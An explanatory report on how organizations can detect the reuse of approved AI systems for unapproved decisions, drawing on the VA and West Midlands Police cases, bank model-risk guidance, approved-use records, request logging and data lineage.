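# Detecting when an approved AI system is reused for other decisions inside an organization

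## How approved AI systems come to be used for other decisions

Repurposing means using an approved AI system for a decision, a population or a degree of reliance that its approval did not cover. A hospital buys a chat tool for office work, and its doctors start drafting patient notes with it. A bank builds a score to decide which customers to telephone, and another department starts using it to set credit limits. In both cases, the software may be identical to what the organization tested, even though people now use it differently. Because engineers mostly monitor the software and its data, an organization can go for months without noticing the new use.

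Some new uses are good, and an organization can approve them after testing. The problem is uses that nobody has reviewed, especially when they contribute to a consequential decision, meaning one that significantly affects a person's money, work, health, liberty or legal position. A system reused to sort the office post will delay the post if it sorts badly, but when a system is reused to decide who gets a loan, a rejected applicant may never learn that software played a part or that nobody had tested it for that purpose.

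### Approved use and the drift away from it

An approved use is the decision, population, users and degree of reliance for which an organization has tested and authorized a system. This is narrower than including the system on a list of permitted products. The degree of reliance is easy to leave out, but a change in reliance creates a different use even if the decision, applicants and staff stay the same. For example, glancing at a score before reading a file is a different use from letting the score settle the case unless somebody objects.

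Validation and authorization are also separate, and an organization can do one without the other. Validation is independent testing of whether a model works well enough for a stated use, while authorization is permission to use it. When a manager gives staff a chat tool and tells them to be sensible, it is hard to say which uses the manager has authorized, and even harder to claim that anyone has validated the tool for them.

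Deployment drift is the gap between a system's approved and actual use that grows each time the system is repurposed, whether or not the model or its data change. The term can be confused with data drift, which is a change in the statistical distribution of a model's inputs. Either can happen without the other, so the usual tools for detecting data drift can miss deployment drift entirely.

### An invented lender

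A hypothetical lender has a model that scores how likely each borrower is to have difficulty with payments. The lender validated and approved the score for choosing which borrowers an adviser calls to offer help before they miss a payment. If a borrower's score is wrong, they may get a call they didn't need or miss one that would have helped.

The card team later starts using the same score to cut credit limits, without anyone retraining the model or changing its code. The team now sends 16,000 of the invented lender's 400,000 monthly scoring requests, or 4%. A wrong score can lead the team to cut a customer's limit wrongly, and the customer may find out when the card is declined at a supermarket.

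Data drift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs, as when more borrowers' incomes fall during a recession. Performance monitoring compares the model's scores with later outcomes, here whether the borrower ran into difficulty. The card team may have changed neither the inputs nor how well the scores match outcomes. It has changed what somebody does with the scores, which need not change any statistic that an analyst computes from inputs, scores and outcomes.

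The card team's customers may differ from the rest, which would shift the inputs, but only slightly because the team sends just 4% of requests. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, and the support team's requests average 30 while the card team's average 40. The average over all requests then rises from 30 to 0.96 × 30 + 0.04 × 40 = 30.4, a change an analyst could reasonably attribute to the time of year.

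The performance figures might even improve. A support call that works prevents the difficulty the model predicted, so the invented lender's records will show some of the score's most useful predictions as errors. Cutting someone's credit limit can help cause the predicted difficulty, and the records will then show the prediction as correct. Anyone who monitored only accuracy would conclude that the model was working well.

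The invented lender also offers staff a general-purpose assistant, a chat tool built on a language model, which it approved for drafting. This is the harder system to track because an employee can ask it to tidy up a letter and, within a minute, use the same text box to ask whether the customer who wrote in deserves a refund.

### Four routes to a new use

The card team reused the system in the simplest way, by applying it to a new decision. In this kind of reuse, the model, the score and perhaps the customers stay the same, but someone bases a different action on the result.

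An approved system can also be used on a new population. Suppose the hypothetical lender buys a smaller rival and starts using the score to choose which of the rival's borrowers receive support calls. The score is approved for that decision, but none of these borrowers were in the validation data. Ordinary monitoring is most likely to detect this kind of reuse, because new people often bring new inputs, though changes from a small group can still be hard to see in data pooled across all borrowers.

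People can come to rely more heavily on an AI system even when it is still used for the same decision and the same population. For example, an adviser whose queue doubles may stop opening the files and accept the software's suggestions unchanged. Those suggestions then determine the outcome, although no setting has changed. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports a roughly similar allegation. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, is investigating a senior Derbyshire officer over the use of Microsoft's AI assistant to make decisions in criminal cases. The allegation remains unproven.

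Other teams can also reuse a model's output through copies. A manager at the invented lender exports a month of scores to a spreadsheet to plan staffing for support calls, and the debt-collection team finds the spreadsheet and uses the scores to rank its cases. The collectors have become a downstream consumer, which is any person, team or program that uses a model's output, directly or through a copy. Because they never send the model a request, their use is harder to notice than the card team's, which generates 16,000 requests a month.

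Real cases are messier than the lender example. They tend to mix these routes, and it can be hard to establish what the organization originally approved.

### Clinical notes at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans. It gives staff two general-purpose assistants, VA GPT, which it built itself, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for work that may involve patient information. The fullest account of how clinical staff used them is *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, published in June 2026 by the department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), an independent watchdog.

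VA OIG's earlier warning, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reported that the Veterans Health Administration had authorized both assistants for use with patient health information. That permission covers what information may go into the tools, but not which clinical tasks the output may be used for. In June, the inspectors were still recommending that VA define those tasks. One of the department's AI leaders told them that the assistants were "not purpose-built as clinical solutions".

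Staff still used the assistants for clinical work. They pasted in clinical information with a prompt, and the assistant drafted a note or summarized the patient's care. This text could go into the health record and support medical decisions. The department's two central AI teams openly supported this use by giving presentations on generative AI in health care, writing tip sheets, and hosting online channels where staff swapped prompts. The case only partly meets the definition of repurposing, because the department had authorized the tools and helped clinicians use them, but had not put them through the testing and monitoring it requires for AI uses it regards as high-impact.

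VA OIG found that the department had no means of measuring clinical use, so the inspectors had to rely on indirect evidence. The best evidence came from an application that two employees had built for sharing prompts. The inspectors classed 79 of its 135 prompts (59%) as clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarization and 6 for something else. People chose which prompts to upload, so the clinical share of all the prompts they typed could be very different. The inspectors also counted 10,997 active users over 90 days on the department's discussion site for VA GPT, but some of these visitors may never have written a clinical note.

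The department did apply safeguards to a similar product it was piloting, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a clinical visit and drafts the note. It classed the scribe as high-impact, the federal category for AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as health. The scribe therefore received testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, user training and added human oversight. The department did not apply these high-impact safeguards to the two chat assistants, although most of the clinical prompts in the sharing application did a similar job. As a result, the safeguards covered a note drafted with the scribe but not the same note drafted with Copilot Chat.

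The department's leaders had reasons. They compared the assistants to search engines and put the responsibility on the individual user. They gave rapid access priority over safeguards that they considered impractical, and one of them described the federal guidance as being to avoid needless bureaucracy and "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The inspectors accepted that the White House budget office's 2025 memorandum on AI does tell agencies to remove unnecessary requirements. They replied that the same memorandum requires risk management in proportion to the anticipated risk, and that the comparison with a search engine fails: a search engine finds links to pages, whereas these assistants transform their sources into new text, such as a medical record entry drafted from the transcript of a visit. (At the time of the review neither assistant could search the web, which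 makes the comparison odder still.)

The argument that users are responsible deserves more consideration than the comparison with search engines. A central office can't test every prompt that a clinician thinks of, and the department's National AI Institute, one of the two teams involved, had three staff. But if clinicians are to be responsible for the risk, somebody has to be able to tell when they make mistakes, and the department had no way to do this. It could not identify afterwards which records an AI assistant had helped to write. The inspectors also searched the safety system where staff report medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mention of AI.

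That zero leaves open whether the AI tools have harmed patients. The AI lead at the department's National Center for Patient Safety explained that a safety manager may file an event under what happened to the patient and never record that an AI tool played a part. In 2025 the center had asked for AI to be added to the system's list of causes, but had not received a decision. The inspectors based their case on the risk of harm. To gauge that risk, they cited a study of AI-written clinical documentation by Asgari and colleagues, which found a hallucination rate of 1.5%, with 44% of the hallucinations serious enough that they might affect diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. The study did not test the VA's assistants on the VA's notes, so the department's own error rate remains unknown.

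Only an outside inspection brought attention to the clinical use. The inspectors give no date on which that use began, so it is impossible to say how late they were, but the January warning came three months after their review opened. Marking every note that an AI assistant had helped to draft would have shown the use sooner and let the department count it. Checking the prompt-sharing application would also have shown it sooner, with less effort, because evidence of clinical use was in plain view there, on a site run by one of the central AI teams. However, the department had no statement of approved clinical uses to compare that evidence with. The health administration has now promised guidance by April 2027.

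The inspectors also used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and documents. In a short and rather good account, they name the tool and the material they gave it, describe checking its output against the sources, and state that their teams do not use AI as the principal basis for decisions. There was no such description of a clinician's use of the same tool.

### Copilot at West Midlands Police

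On 16 October 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises the city council on crowd safety, decided that fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend their team's match at Aston Villa the following month. West Midlands Police had pressed for the ban. After public criticism the group met again, and the police gave it a written report setting out the intelligence behind their recommendation. The report listed Maccabi's most recent match in the United Kingdom as one against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

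The claim came from Microsoft Copilot. Guildford (2026), then the chief constable, gave the dates in a letter to Parliament. The force's intelligence manager used Copilot on 5 September 2025 to find out when Maccabi had last played in the country. The silver commander, the officer who planned the operation, received the result by email the same day and included it in the plan. On 17 September the intelligence manager presented it at the first "gold" meeting, where senior officers set the strategy. It entered the report for the advisory group on 23 October, 48 days after the search. By then it looked like something the police knew. This is the route through copies, in which nobody after the intelligence manager needed to open Copilot.

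Whether it also counts as repurposing depends on what the force had authorized, and there is little public information about that. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, traced the false match to Copilot in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* but did not discuss what the force allowed staff to do with the tool. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee wrote in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) that later evidence from the force "suggests that the use of Copilot was unauthorised".

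According to minutes quoted in The JC, a British Jewish newspaper, an assistant chief constable told an ethics panel on 17 September that the force had already written rules on access to Copilot and its permissible uses. Training was still being planned, and the tool would go to office-based support staff, not frontline officers. The imaginary match came up at the gold meeting on the same day as the panel. The quoted minutes do not list the permissible uses or show whether the rules applied on 5 September. An intelligence manager could plausibly have been one of the intended office staff, and would then have had proper access to Copilot but used it improperly. Without the policy's text, the case is best described as unsanctioned use of an available tool.

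People outside the force were asking about the match well before its chief constable, Guildford, could explain it. On 1 December he told the Home Affairs Committee that the error came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he told the committee that the force did not use AI and blamed a Google search. The force's football officer had also run a Google search, which may explain some of the confusion. Guildford learned about Copilot on 9 January, 126 days after the search. The committee concluded that he had not deliberately misled it, but that others in the force already knew by 6 January. Cooke's inspectors learned that AI was involved from an interviewee, who called the match "an AI hallucination".

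Nobody has shown that the advisory group would have decided against banning the fans without Copilot's wrong information. The report containing the false match reached the group a week after it had decided on the ban. Some AI material did arrive earlier. The committee found that a police letter of 10 October included questionable claims about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam, and that some of them came from an AI search. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the later report, including the false match and several exaggerations of what Dutch police had said or written, and he attributed the problem to confirmation bias. Copilot supplied wrong information to officers who were already inclined to think badly of the visiting fans.

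Individual responsibility is also unsettled. In August 2026 the IOPC (2026) announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and then did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has made no findings. The JC reported that the force's acting chief constable had turned Copilot off until the force had guidelines and better oversight in place.

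A log of Copilot queries, if someone had read it, would have shown in September that staff were using the tool for match intelligence. A source line in the email of 5 September would have taken less effort. If the email had named Copilot as the source of the West Ham match, and that label had stayed with the claim in the plan and the report, any officer who handled it could have seen that it needed checking. Guildford would also have known where the claim came from before he first faced the committee. The force's existing checks might not have been enough on their own. Cooke found that some of the report's contents had never passed through the dedicated intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing it. But an intelligence manager had started the search, so a rule that sent everything through the intelligence staff could have returned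 the claim to the person who found it.

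## Recording the approved use so that departures can be seen

Nobody can show that a use is unapproved without a statement of what the organization approved, and the VA had none for clinical uses of its assistants. Banks are a good source of examples because US regulators have asked them to write such statements since 2011.

### US guidance on bank models

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known to bankers as SR 11-7. It identifies two main sources of risk: a model may contain errors, or people may use a sound model for something it does not suit. According to the guidance, a bank might stretch a model deliberately, by applying it to a new product, or inadvertently, as markets or customers change. The invented lender's card team falls somewhere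 between, since it chose the new use on purpose but the people responsible for the score never heard about it.

The agencies asked each bank to keep a model inventory, a register of its models and their owners. Each entry was to cover the purpose and products the model was designed for, "actual or expected usage, and any restrictions on use", and how long the bank expected the model to remain valid. Control staff were to have the authority to restrict a model's use, and internal auditors were to check that the inventory was accurate and complete. Under the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), monitoring included confirming that the bank was using the model as intended and that any extension beyond its original scope was valid. Banks were to review every model at least once a year.

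In the 2011 text, the agencies also warned that users rarely challenge a model whose results suit them, and may believe the risk is low because the results look good for the bank. The invented lender's card team is happy with the score, so it has little reason to report itself.

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, also OCC Bulletin 2026-13). They kept, almost word for word, the warning that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if somebody misapplies it. They also wrote that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk. A bank that extends a model should consider further analysis of the new use and its limitations, and review whether existing controls can manage the risk.

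However, the agencies dropped the list of what an inventory should contain. They now describe keeping an inventory as common industry practice and ask only that an effective one hold "sufficient information to understand model risks". They also define monitoring as checking whether a model performs as expected, and no longer mention checking whether the bank is using it as intended. The advice on extending a model is sensible, but it only helps a bank that knows it is extending one. The invented lender doesn't know this, and the new text gives it less help in finding out than the old text did.

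Under the new treatment of minor models, a bank that considers a model immaterial may do little more than identify it, monitor its performance, and watch for conditions that could make its use material. The bank judges materiality from the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much the output affects the bank's business decisions. The invented lender's score would probably start out as immaterial, because it only helped decide who was offered help by telephone. It became much more important once the card team used it to cut credit limits. Performance monitoring would miss that change, so the lender would depend on somebody having written down which conditions to watch for.

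After the change, the consultancy KPMG advised banks to define an "immaterial" category with light controls. It also advised them to remove from their inventories any tools that no longer count as models, after confirming that other controls would cover them. This is reasonable advice for a bank with hundreds of models, but a clear statement of use is especially valuable for models in the light category because staff have few other reasons to look at them again. The agencies' definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets. Debt collectors at the invented lender sort a spreadsheet of copied scores, and a clerk who reviewed only that file could reasonably conclude that it contains no model.

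The first of the guidance's three large limits is that banks do not have to follow it. The agencies state that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, but they can still act if poor management of model risk results in violations of law or unsafe or unsound practices.

Bank size is another limit on the guidance. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may apply to smaller ones with unusual exposure to model risk. The FDIC's earlier threshold was far lower. It did not expect the 2011 guidance to apply to banks with under $1 billion in assets unless their model use was significant, complex or risky (FDIC, 2024). If the hypothetical lender is a US bank with 400,000 borrowers who owe an average of $10,000 each, its loans total $4 billion, which puts it above the FDIC's old threshold and well below the new one.

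The agencies also excluded generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. They called both "novel and rapidly evolving" and left each bank to choose suitable controls under its own risk management. So even if the invented lender were large enough, the guidance would cover its score but not its general-purpose assistant.

### The British and Canadian versions

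The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's regulatory arm, asks more directly about actual use. Under its supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which took effect in May 2024, a model inventory should capture each model's purpose and use, such as "the intended use of the model with a comparison to its actual use". The US agencies had asked in 2011 for actual *or* expected usage, so a bank could record the expected usage when it approved a model and never update it. To make the PRA's comparison, a bank has to find out how people are using the model.

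The PRA's example also includes the model's operating boundaries, which it defines as the range of data that developers used to estimate the model, including how the inputs vary together. Suppose the invented lender's developers used data on borrowers aged 21 to 75 with incomes from $12,000 to $90,000. A 21-year-old who earns $90,000 is within both ranges, but could be outside the boundaries if the data contained nobody similar. The boundaries help to reveal when the model is used on a new population, such as the borrowers of the smaller rival that the lender bought. If the card team uses the model to cut customers' limits, the boundaries don't reveal this new decision, because all of those customers may be well inside them.

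Two other parts of SS1/23 support the comparison. Banks should document who uses each model, and those users are accountable for keeping to its intended purpose. Monitoring should also assess whether anyone has used the model beyond its intended use, and whether that use "has delivered acceptable results". The PRA counts anyone who bases a business decision on a model's output as a user, so the invented lender's debt collectors would count even though they have only opened a spreadsheet. The phrase about acceptable results is less helpful, because the card team could point to lower losses and call its results acceptable without anyone having checked how many customers lost credit they could have repaid.

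According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, SS1/23 applies to models regardless of technology, but only at UK banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to calculate their regulatory capital with their own models. It does not apply to a small lender without that permission.

Canada has chosen wider coverage. From 1 May 2027, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) will apply its *Guideline E-23* to every financial institution it regulates, including insurers, in proportion to size and risk. The guideline's definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. Firms complained that this definition was too broad. Munipalle replied in OSFI's letter accompanying the final text, also titled *Guideline E-23*, that OSFI had left it broad on purpose.

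OSFI's minimum list of inventory fields includes "approved uses of the model", its limitations, its approver and its next review date. The list does not include operating boundaries or a comparison with actual use. OSFI expects monitoring to cover actual use, by verifying that a model is still within its original scope and tracking changes in how people use it. If the use changes materially, the institution should reconsider the model's risk rating.

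E-23 has two gaps that matter for repurposing. Institutions need to record approved uses only for models with more than negligible risk. For the rest, OSFI asks for a shorter entry that includes a description of "key features and use", so the hypothetical lender's support-call score might never have a list of approved uses. OSFI's list of events that should prompt an independent review also includes changes to the algorithm and the data, but not a change of use. An institution could close this second gap by treating a material change in usage as a modification, which the guideline seems to allow.

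Of the three regulators, the PRA has the most useful inventory entry for detecting repurposing, but OSFI has better coverage. None of them provides wording that would make an entry precise enough to check.

### Writing a record that staff can check

An approved-use record is a short statement of the conditions under which an organization's approval holds. A good way to test each line is to ask what someone would have to observe to conclude that a user had departed from it. If there is no such observation, the line is too vague. The invented lender's record for its score could look like this:

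| Field | Entry | Evidence of a departure |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Choosing which borrowers an adviser calls to offer help before they miss a payment | Staff cite the score as a reason for any other action |
| Population | Borrowers who took out their loan with the lender and have not missed a payment | A request concerns a borrower from the acquired rival, or one already behind on payments |
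| Permitted callers | The support team's scheduling program; copies stay within that team | Another account requests a score, or another team holds a copy |
| Degree of reliance | An adviser reads the borrower's file before each call and may decide not to call | Advisers make calls without opening the files |
| Expected volume | 384,000 requests a month from the scheduling program, plus or minus 5%; none from elsewhere | The program's total leaves that range, or any other account has a total above zero |
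| Forbidden uses | Credit limits, loan applications, interest rates and debt collection; any use not listed in this record needs approval first | One of these teams receives or cites scores |
| Owner | The head of customer support, who can suspend access | The post is empty, or its holder cannot name the score's users |
| Expiry date | 30 June 2027, when access ends unless the lender renews the approval | Requests continue after that date |

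The decision field should name an action and the person who takes it. "Assessing financial difficulty" describes what the score measures, and the card team could truthfully say it assessed financial difficulty before cutting anyone's limit. "Choosing which borrowers an adviser calls" leaves much less room for argument. The population field should match the people in the validation data, so the validator is the right person to write it.

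"Permitted callers" means the programs and accounts that may request a score. In the invented lender's record, the field also covers copies, because a rule about requests alone would not affect the debt collectors. Each team needs its own account, because if the card team uses the support team's credentials, its requests will appear to come from a permitted caller.

The lender should set expected volume for each caller separately. The support program sends 384,000 requests a month, so a 5% allowance permits up to 403,200. The card team's 16,000 requests bring the total to 400,000, so a check on the total would raise no alarm. With separate figures, the card team's expected volume is zero and its first request is a departure. If the card team used the support program's credentials, however, that program's volume would appear only 4.2% too high, which is within the allowance. The lender would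 then have to find the new use some other way, perhaps by asking the card team how it sets limits.

Reliance is the hardest field to make checkable. An adviser who accepts every suggestion within two seconds still complies with "A human makes the final decision." Specifying an action that leaves a trace, such as opening the file, works better. An adviser can still open a file without reading it, but the lender can at least notice when advisers stop opening files.

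A list of forbidden uses is helpful even though the record already states what the lender approved, because people tend to stretch an approval to nearby uses. Naming the most tempting ones in advance avoids a later argument about whether cutting a limit counts as supporting the customer. Staff may read the list as complete and assume that anything missing from it is allowed, so the entry ends by requiring approval for every unlisted use.

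The owner needs enough authority to stop a use, as the US agencies recognized in 2011 when they asked for control staff who could restrict models. An expiry date also works better than a review date, because access ends even if everyone forgets the date, and somebody then complains, whereas a missed review lets the approval continue. Losing access could interrupt a service that helps people, so the lender should warn the owner a couple of months ahead.

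Suppose the score's entry in the hypothetical lender's inventory had read only "supports customer management". Calling a struggling borrower is customer management, but so are cutting the borrower's credit limit, raising their interest rate and sending their debt to collectors. An auditor with perfect logs could compare every request with this entry and find no departures. Whoever wrote the entry may have been honest. A broad entry saves the owner from asking for permission again, and this one probably looked harmless when the score had only one use.

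Records can also be too narrow. If the invented lender's record specified the office where its advisers sit, moving them across the street would count as a departure, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. A detail belongs in the record if changing it would make the validation results less relevant or change what an error does to a customer, and moving the office would do neither. Once the record is precise, the lender can compare it with logs of requests and copies and decide whether a new use needs fresh validation.

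### Approving a general-purpose assistant

The same form works badly for the invented lender's general-purpose assistant. The lender has no single decision to enter. All staff are permitted callers, the population is anyone whose name might appear in a letter, and the volume changes with how busy people are. An employee can copy a reply into an email, where nobody can see how heavily the recipient relies on it. The lender also can't fully validate the assistant until the lender has stated some uses for it.

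Many organizations approve a product rather than a particular use of it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article on the 2026 guidance, says that most institutions have an AI committee, a ban on unsanctioned tools and a list of approved ones, and that these measures are necessary but insufficient. The article is mainly concerned with whether a bank can prove that staff obey the ban. Repurposing is a further problem because staff can do it without breaking the ban, for example by asking an approved assistant whether a customer deserves a refund.

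One remedy is to list permitted tasks, such as drafting letters, summarizing documents and correcting grammar. Staff can understand the list quickly, and the lender can test the assistant on each task. But a permitted task can still determine a consequential decision. An adviser at the invented lender might ask for a summary of a ten-page hardship application and then decide from the summary alone. If the assistant leaves out the applicant's illness, the lender may refuse help it would otherwise have given, even though the adviser used the assistant only for summarizing. The list will also omit many harmless tasks that staff find useful. If the lender forbids those, some employees may turn to personal accounts that it can't see.

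The other remedy is to list the consequential decisions that need separate approval and allow most other work. For the invented lender, these could be lending, credit limits, refunds, hardship requests, hiring and discipline. This list is shorter, and it should last longer because it depends on the lender's business, which changes more slowly than AI models' abilities. It would cover the refund question, and also the hardship summary if the lender words the rule to include any material that staff use to make the decision.

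A list of decisions would miss work that nobody yet connects with a decision. When the intelligence manager at West Midlands Police asked Copilot about a past football match, the search could easily have passed for background research. The list also depends on staff recognizing when they are contributing to a decision, and it does little about errors that cause harm without a formal decision, such as a letter that gives a customer the wrong payment date.

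The list of decisions is the better basis for approval because it directs attention to cases where an error could do serious harm. Permitted tasks are still useful as examples under it. The invented lender could write that staff may use the assistant to draft a letter explaining a refund decision they have already made, but need separate approval to use it to recommend the decision or summarize the evidence for it. This rule is specific enough for the lender to detect when an employee breaks it, unlike "use the assistant responsibly".

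In autumn 2026 the OCC also suggested basing risk ratings on potential consequences, the transfer of agency and the degree of human oversight, rather than on technical sophistication. Its framework for bank examiners (OCC, 2026) covers generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", and begins with a system's defined purpose and permitted use. But the OCC's summary describes purpose as the actions a system may execute, which suits an agent that moves money better than an assistant whose users take the actions themselves. Its example of lower risk is a sophisticated model limited to internal drafting. That rating is fair if the limit holds, but nothing in the software limits the invented lender's assistant to drafting.

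### How much regulators should prescribe

The US agencies defend their lighter approach on the ground that banks differ. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the new guidance, the OCC argues that a practice that works at one bank may be inappropriate at another that has different risks or uses a model for a different purpose. The agencies also cite changes in technology and feedback from the industry. A small bank with three simple models gains little from paperwork designed for a bank with a thousand. Detailed instructions for generative AI could also be out of date within months. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) says regulators have signaled that the pace of progress makes definitive guidance impractical, but insists that banks must still face the risks.

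The American Banker article accepts much of this. It grants that applying the 2011 guidance rigidly to language models was slowing thoughtful deployment, and that the agencies were right to remove a framework that did not fit. But it objects that they did not replace it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its generative AI, the article argues, and the bank will have to answer without knowing what they consider adequate.

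Events have partly supported that prediction. By June 2026, regulators were asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The OCC's framework followed in the autumn. It partly answers the complaint about a missing replacement, but the OCC describes its considerations as illustrative and leaves much to examiners' judgment. The federal agencies excluded agentic AI, while state attorneys general have called on Congress to move in the opposite direction, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

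Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers, has declined to write rules specifically for AI. In October 2026 it published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of examples of good and poor practice. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), an article from the law firm Latham & Watkins, reports that firms had welcomed the absence of special rules but struggled to work out how the existing ones applied to new uses of AI. Without special rules, each firm has to work out for itself what a regulator would accept.

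To detect repurposing, a regulator needs to require only a statement of the approved use and a periodic comparison with the actual use. The PRA and OSFI ask for roughly this and still let firms adjust the effort to the risk. If a bank with 500 models spent two hours writing a record for each, the work would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year for one person. Finding out the actual uses would take longer, but the bank could begin with the models whose scores other teams would most want to reuse. The US agencies could have kept their 2011 sentence on usage and restrictions without giving up much flexibility, especially since they had offered it only as a general guideline.

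An entry can fill a required field and still be too vague to be useful. A Canadian bank could write "supports customer management" under approved uses and still fill in every field on OSFI's list. An examiner could expose the problem by asking the model's owner to name one use that the entry rules out.

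## Logging requests and tracing where the outputs go

To tell whether staff have used a system for something other than its approved purpose, an organization needs evidence of who requested an output and what they did with it. Ordinary software logs cover only the request, typically recording its time, account and size, which is enough to send a bill or investigate a crash. The purpose usually becomes visible later, in another system, when somebody changes a credit limit or closes a complaint. The hypothetical lender therefore has to log more about each request and link that log to its records of decisions.

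### What to put in a log entry

Suppose the invented lender's card team requests a score for one customer. A useful log entry would give the time and seven other things:

| Field | Example | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Card-limits program, employee 2217 | Whether the approved-use record permits this caller |
| Declared purpose | Choosing support calls | What the caller claimed |
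| Model version | 3.2 | Whether the lender validated this version |
| Input reference | Customer 81544, data as of 3 November 2026 | Whether the customer belongs to the approved population |
| Output | 63 | Whether later decisions follow the score |
| Destination | A table in the card team's database | Which team received the score |
| Resulting decision | Credit-limit change 90217 | What somebody did with the score |

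Here the declared purpose conflicts with the last two fields, and an analyst could find every such conflict with a short query. The input reference points to stored data, so the lender doesn't have to copy a customer's finances into another file. This works only if the lender keeps the data as it stood on that date.

The resulting decision is the hardest field to fill because the decision has not been made when the model returns the score. The program that changes the limit has to add the decision's identifier to the log afterwards, or store the score's identifier with the new limit. If the lender can make only one improvement to its logs, it should probably record this link between score and decision.

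Cloud companies face a related problem when they sell AI services to customers they barely know. In *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) list the evidence these companies could use to spot misuse: details of each request, the input, the response, and anything derived from them, such as a profile of typical use. They note that these companies charge by the request and so already keep some of this information. An employer could also start by charging for requests. If the invented lender billed each department for its scores, a manager in the card team would have to approve the charge. The list omits what the customer did with the response, which an employer can often observe but a cloud company rarely can.

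An organization also has to choose which fields to log before it knows what it will need to find out. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) treats this choice as an open problem that gets harder when several AI systems interact at speed. An AI agent at the invented lender might handle a complaint by requesting a support score, looking up a balance and changing a limit, all within a few seconds and under an employee's login. The log should name both the agent and the employee, and every step should carry the same task identifier. Otherwise an investigator will see three seemingly unrelated requests that appear to have been made by the employee.

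### A credential for each approved use

A credential is the key or password a program uses to identify itself. When two teams share one, the log doesn't show which team sent a request. Teams usually share credentials because the existing one works and getting a new one means filling out a form and waiting two weeks.

The remedy is to issue a separate access key for each approved use, not just for each team. If the invented lender later approves the score for planning staff numbers as well as for choosing calls, the support team would have one key for each use. The key would then identify the approval, so nobody would have to pick a purpose from a menu. The lender can give each key its own expected volume and expiry date, and can switch one off without interrupting the other. It can also tie a key to the server that runs the approved program, so that a copied key won't work anywhere else.

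Credentials still control only the request. Many organizations also use a person's role to determine which data they may open and for what purpose. But Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) point out in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* that someone with the right role can still use the data for something else. For example, an adviser with a valid key can read a score aloud to a friend in the card team.

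### Consumers the owner does not know about

Programs can also get a model's output without a key to the model. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, call such programs "undeclared consumers" when they use the output silently. Drawing on experience at Google, they describe how a team makes its predictions widely available or writes them to files, and engineers elsewhere use them because they are convenient, especially near a deadline.

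Their main worry is that the owner will change the model and break another team's program that depends on it. Suppose the invented lender's support team rescales its score, so that 70 now means what 60 used to mean, and adjusts its own call list to match. The card team's program still cuts limits at 60, so it starts cutting the limits of customers it would have left alone the week before, and the support team has no reason to check.

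Sculley and colleagues also describe "correction cascades", in which a team takes a model built for one problem and trains a small second model to adjust its output for a slightly different problem. This can easily hide repurposing, even if nobody intends it to. The card team in the invented example could feed the support score and some account details into a new model called "limit risk". The team's decision records would then list only limit risk, and a search for the support score would find nothing.

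The paper doesn't count undeclared consumers, so it doesn't show how common they are, but its remedies are practical. The main one is restricting access, because undeclared consumers are hard to detect in a system that wasn't designed to guard against them. The paper also criticizes the habit of passing predictions around as bare numbers, without saying which model produced them or how to use them. Anyone at the invented lender who finds a column named "risk" could think of many uses for it. The name "support_call_score_not_for_credit" is ugly, but the card team would at least have had to ignore the warning deliberately. The lender should also log who reads the tables that hold its scores.

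### Data lineage and where it breaks

Data lineage is a record of where each table or program gets its data. Software can compile much of this record from the queries that create the tables. At the invented lender, the chain might run from the model to a table of scores, then to a call-planning table, then to a table of card customers, and finally to the program that sets limits. An analyst who followed it forward from the model would find the card team's use of the scores without examining any requests.

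Tracking lineage by table produces false alarms, because the card team may have wanted the call-planning table only for its telephone numbers. Tracking it by column avoids most of these, but shows only that a score could have reached a decision. An analyst still has to find out whether anyone used the score.

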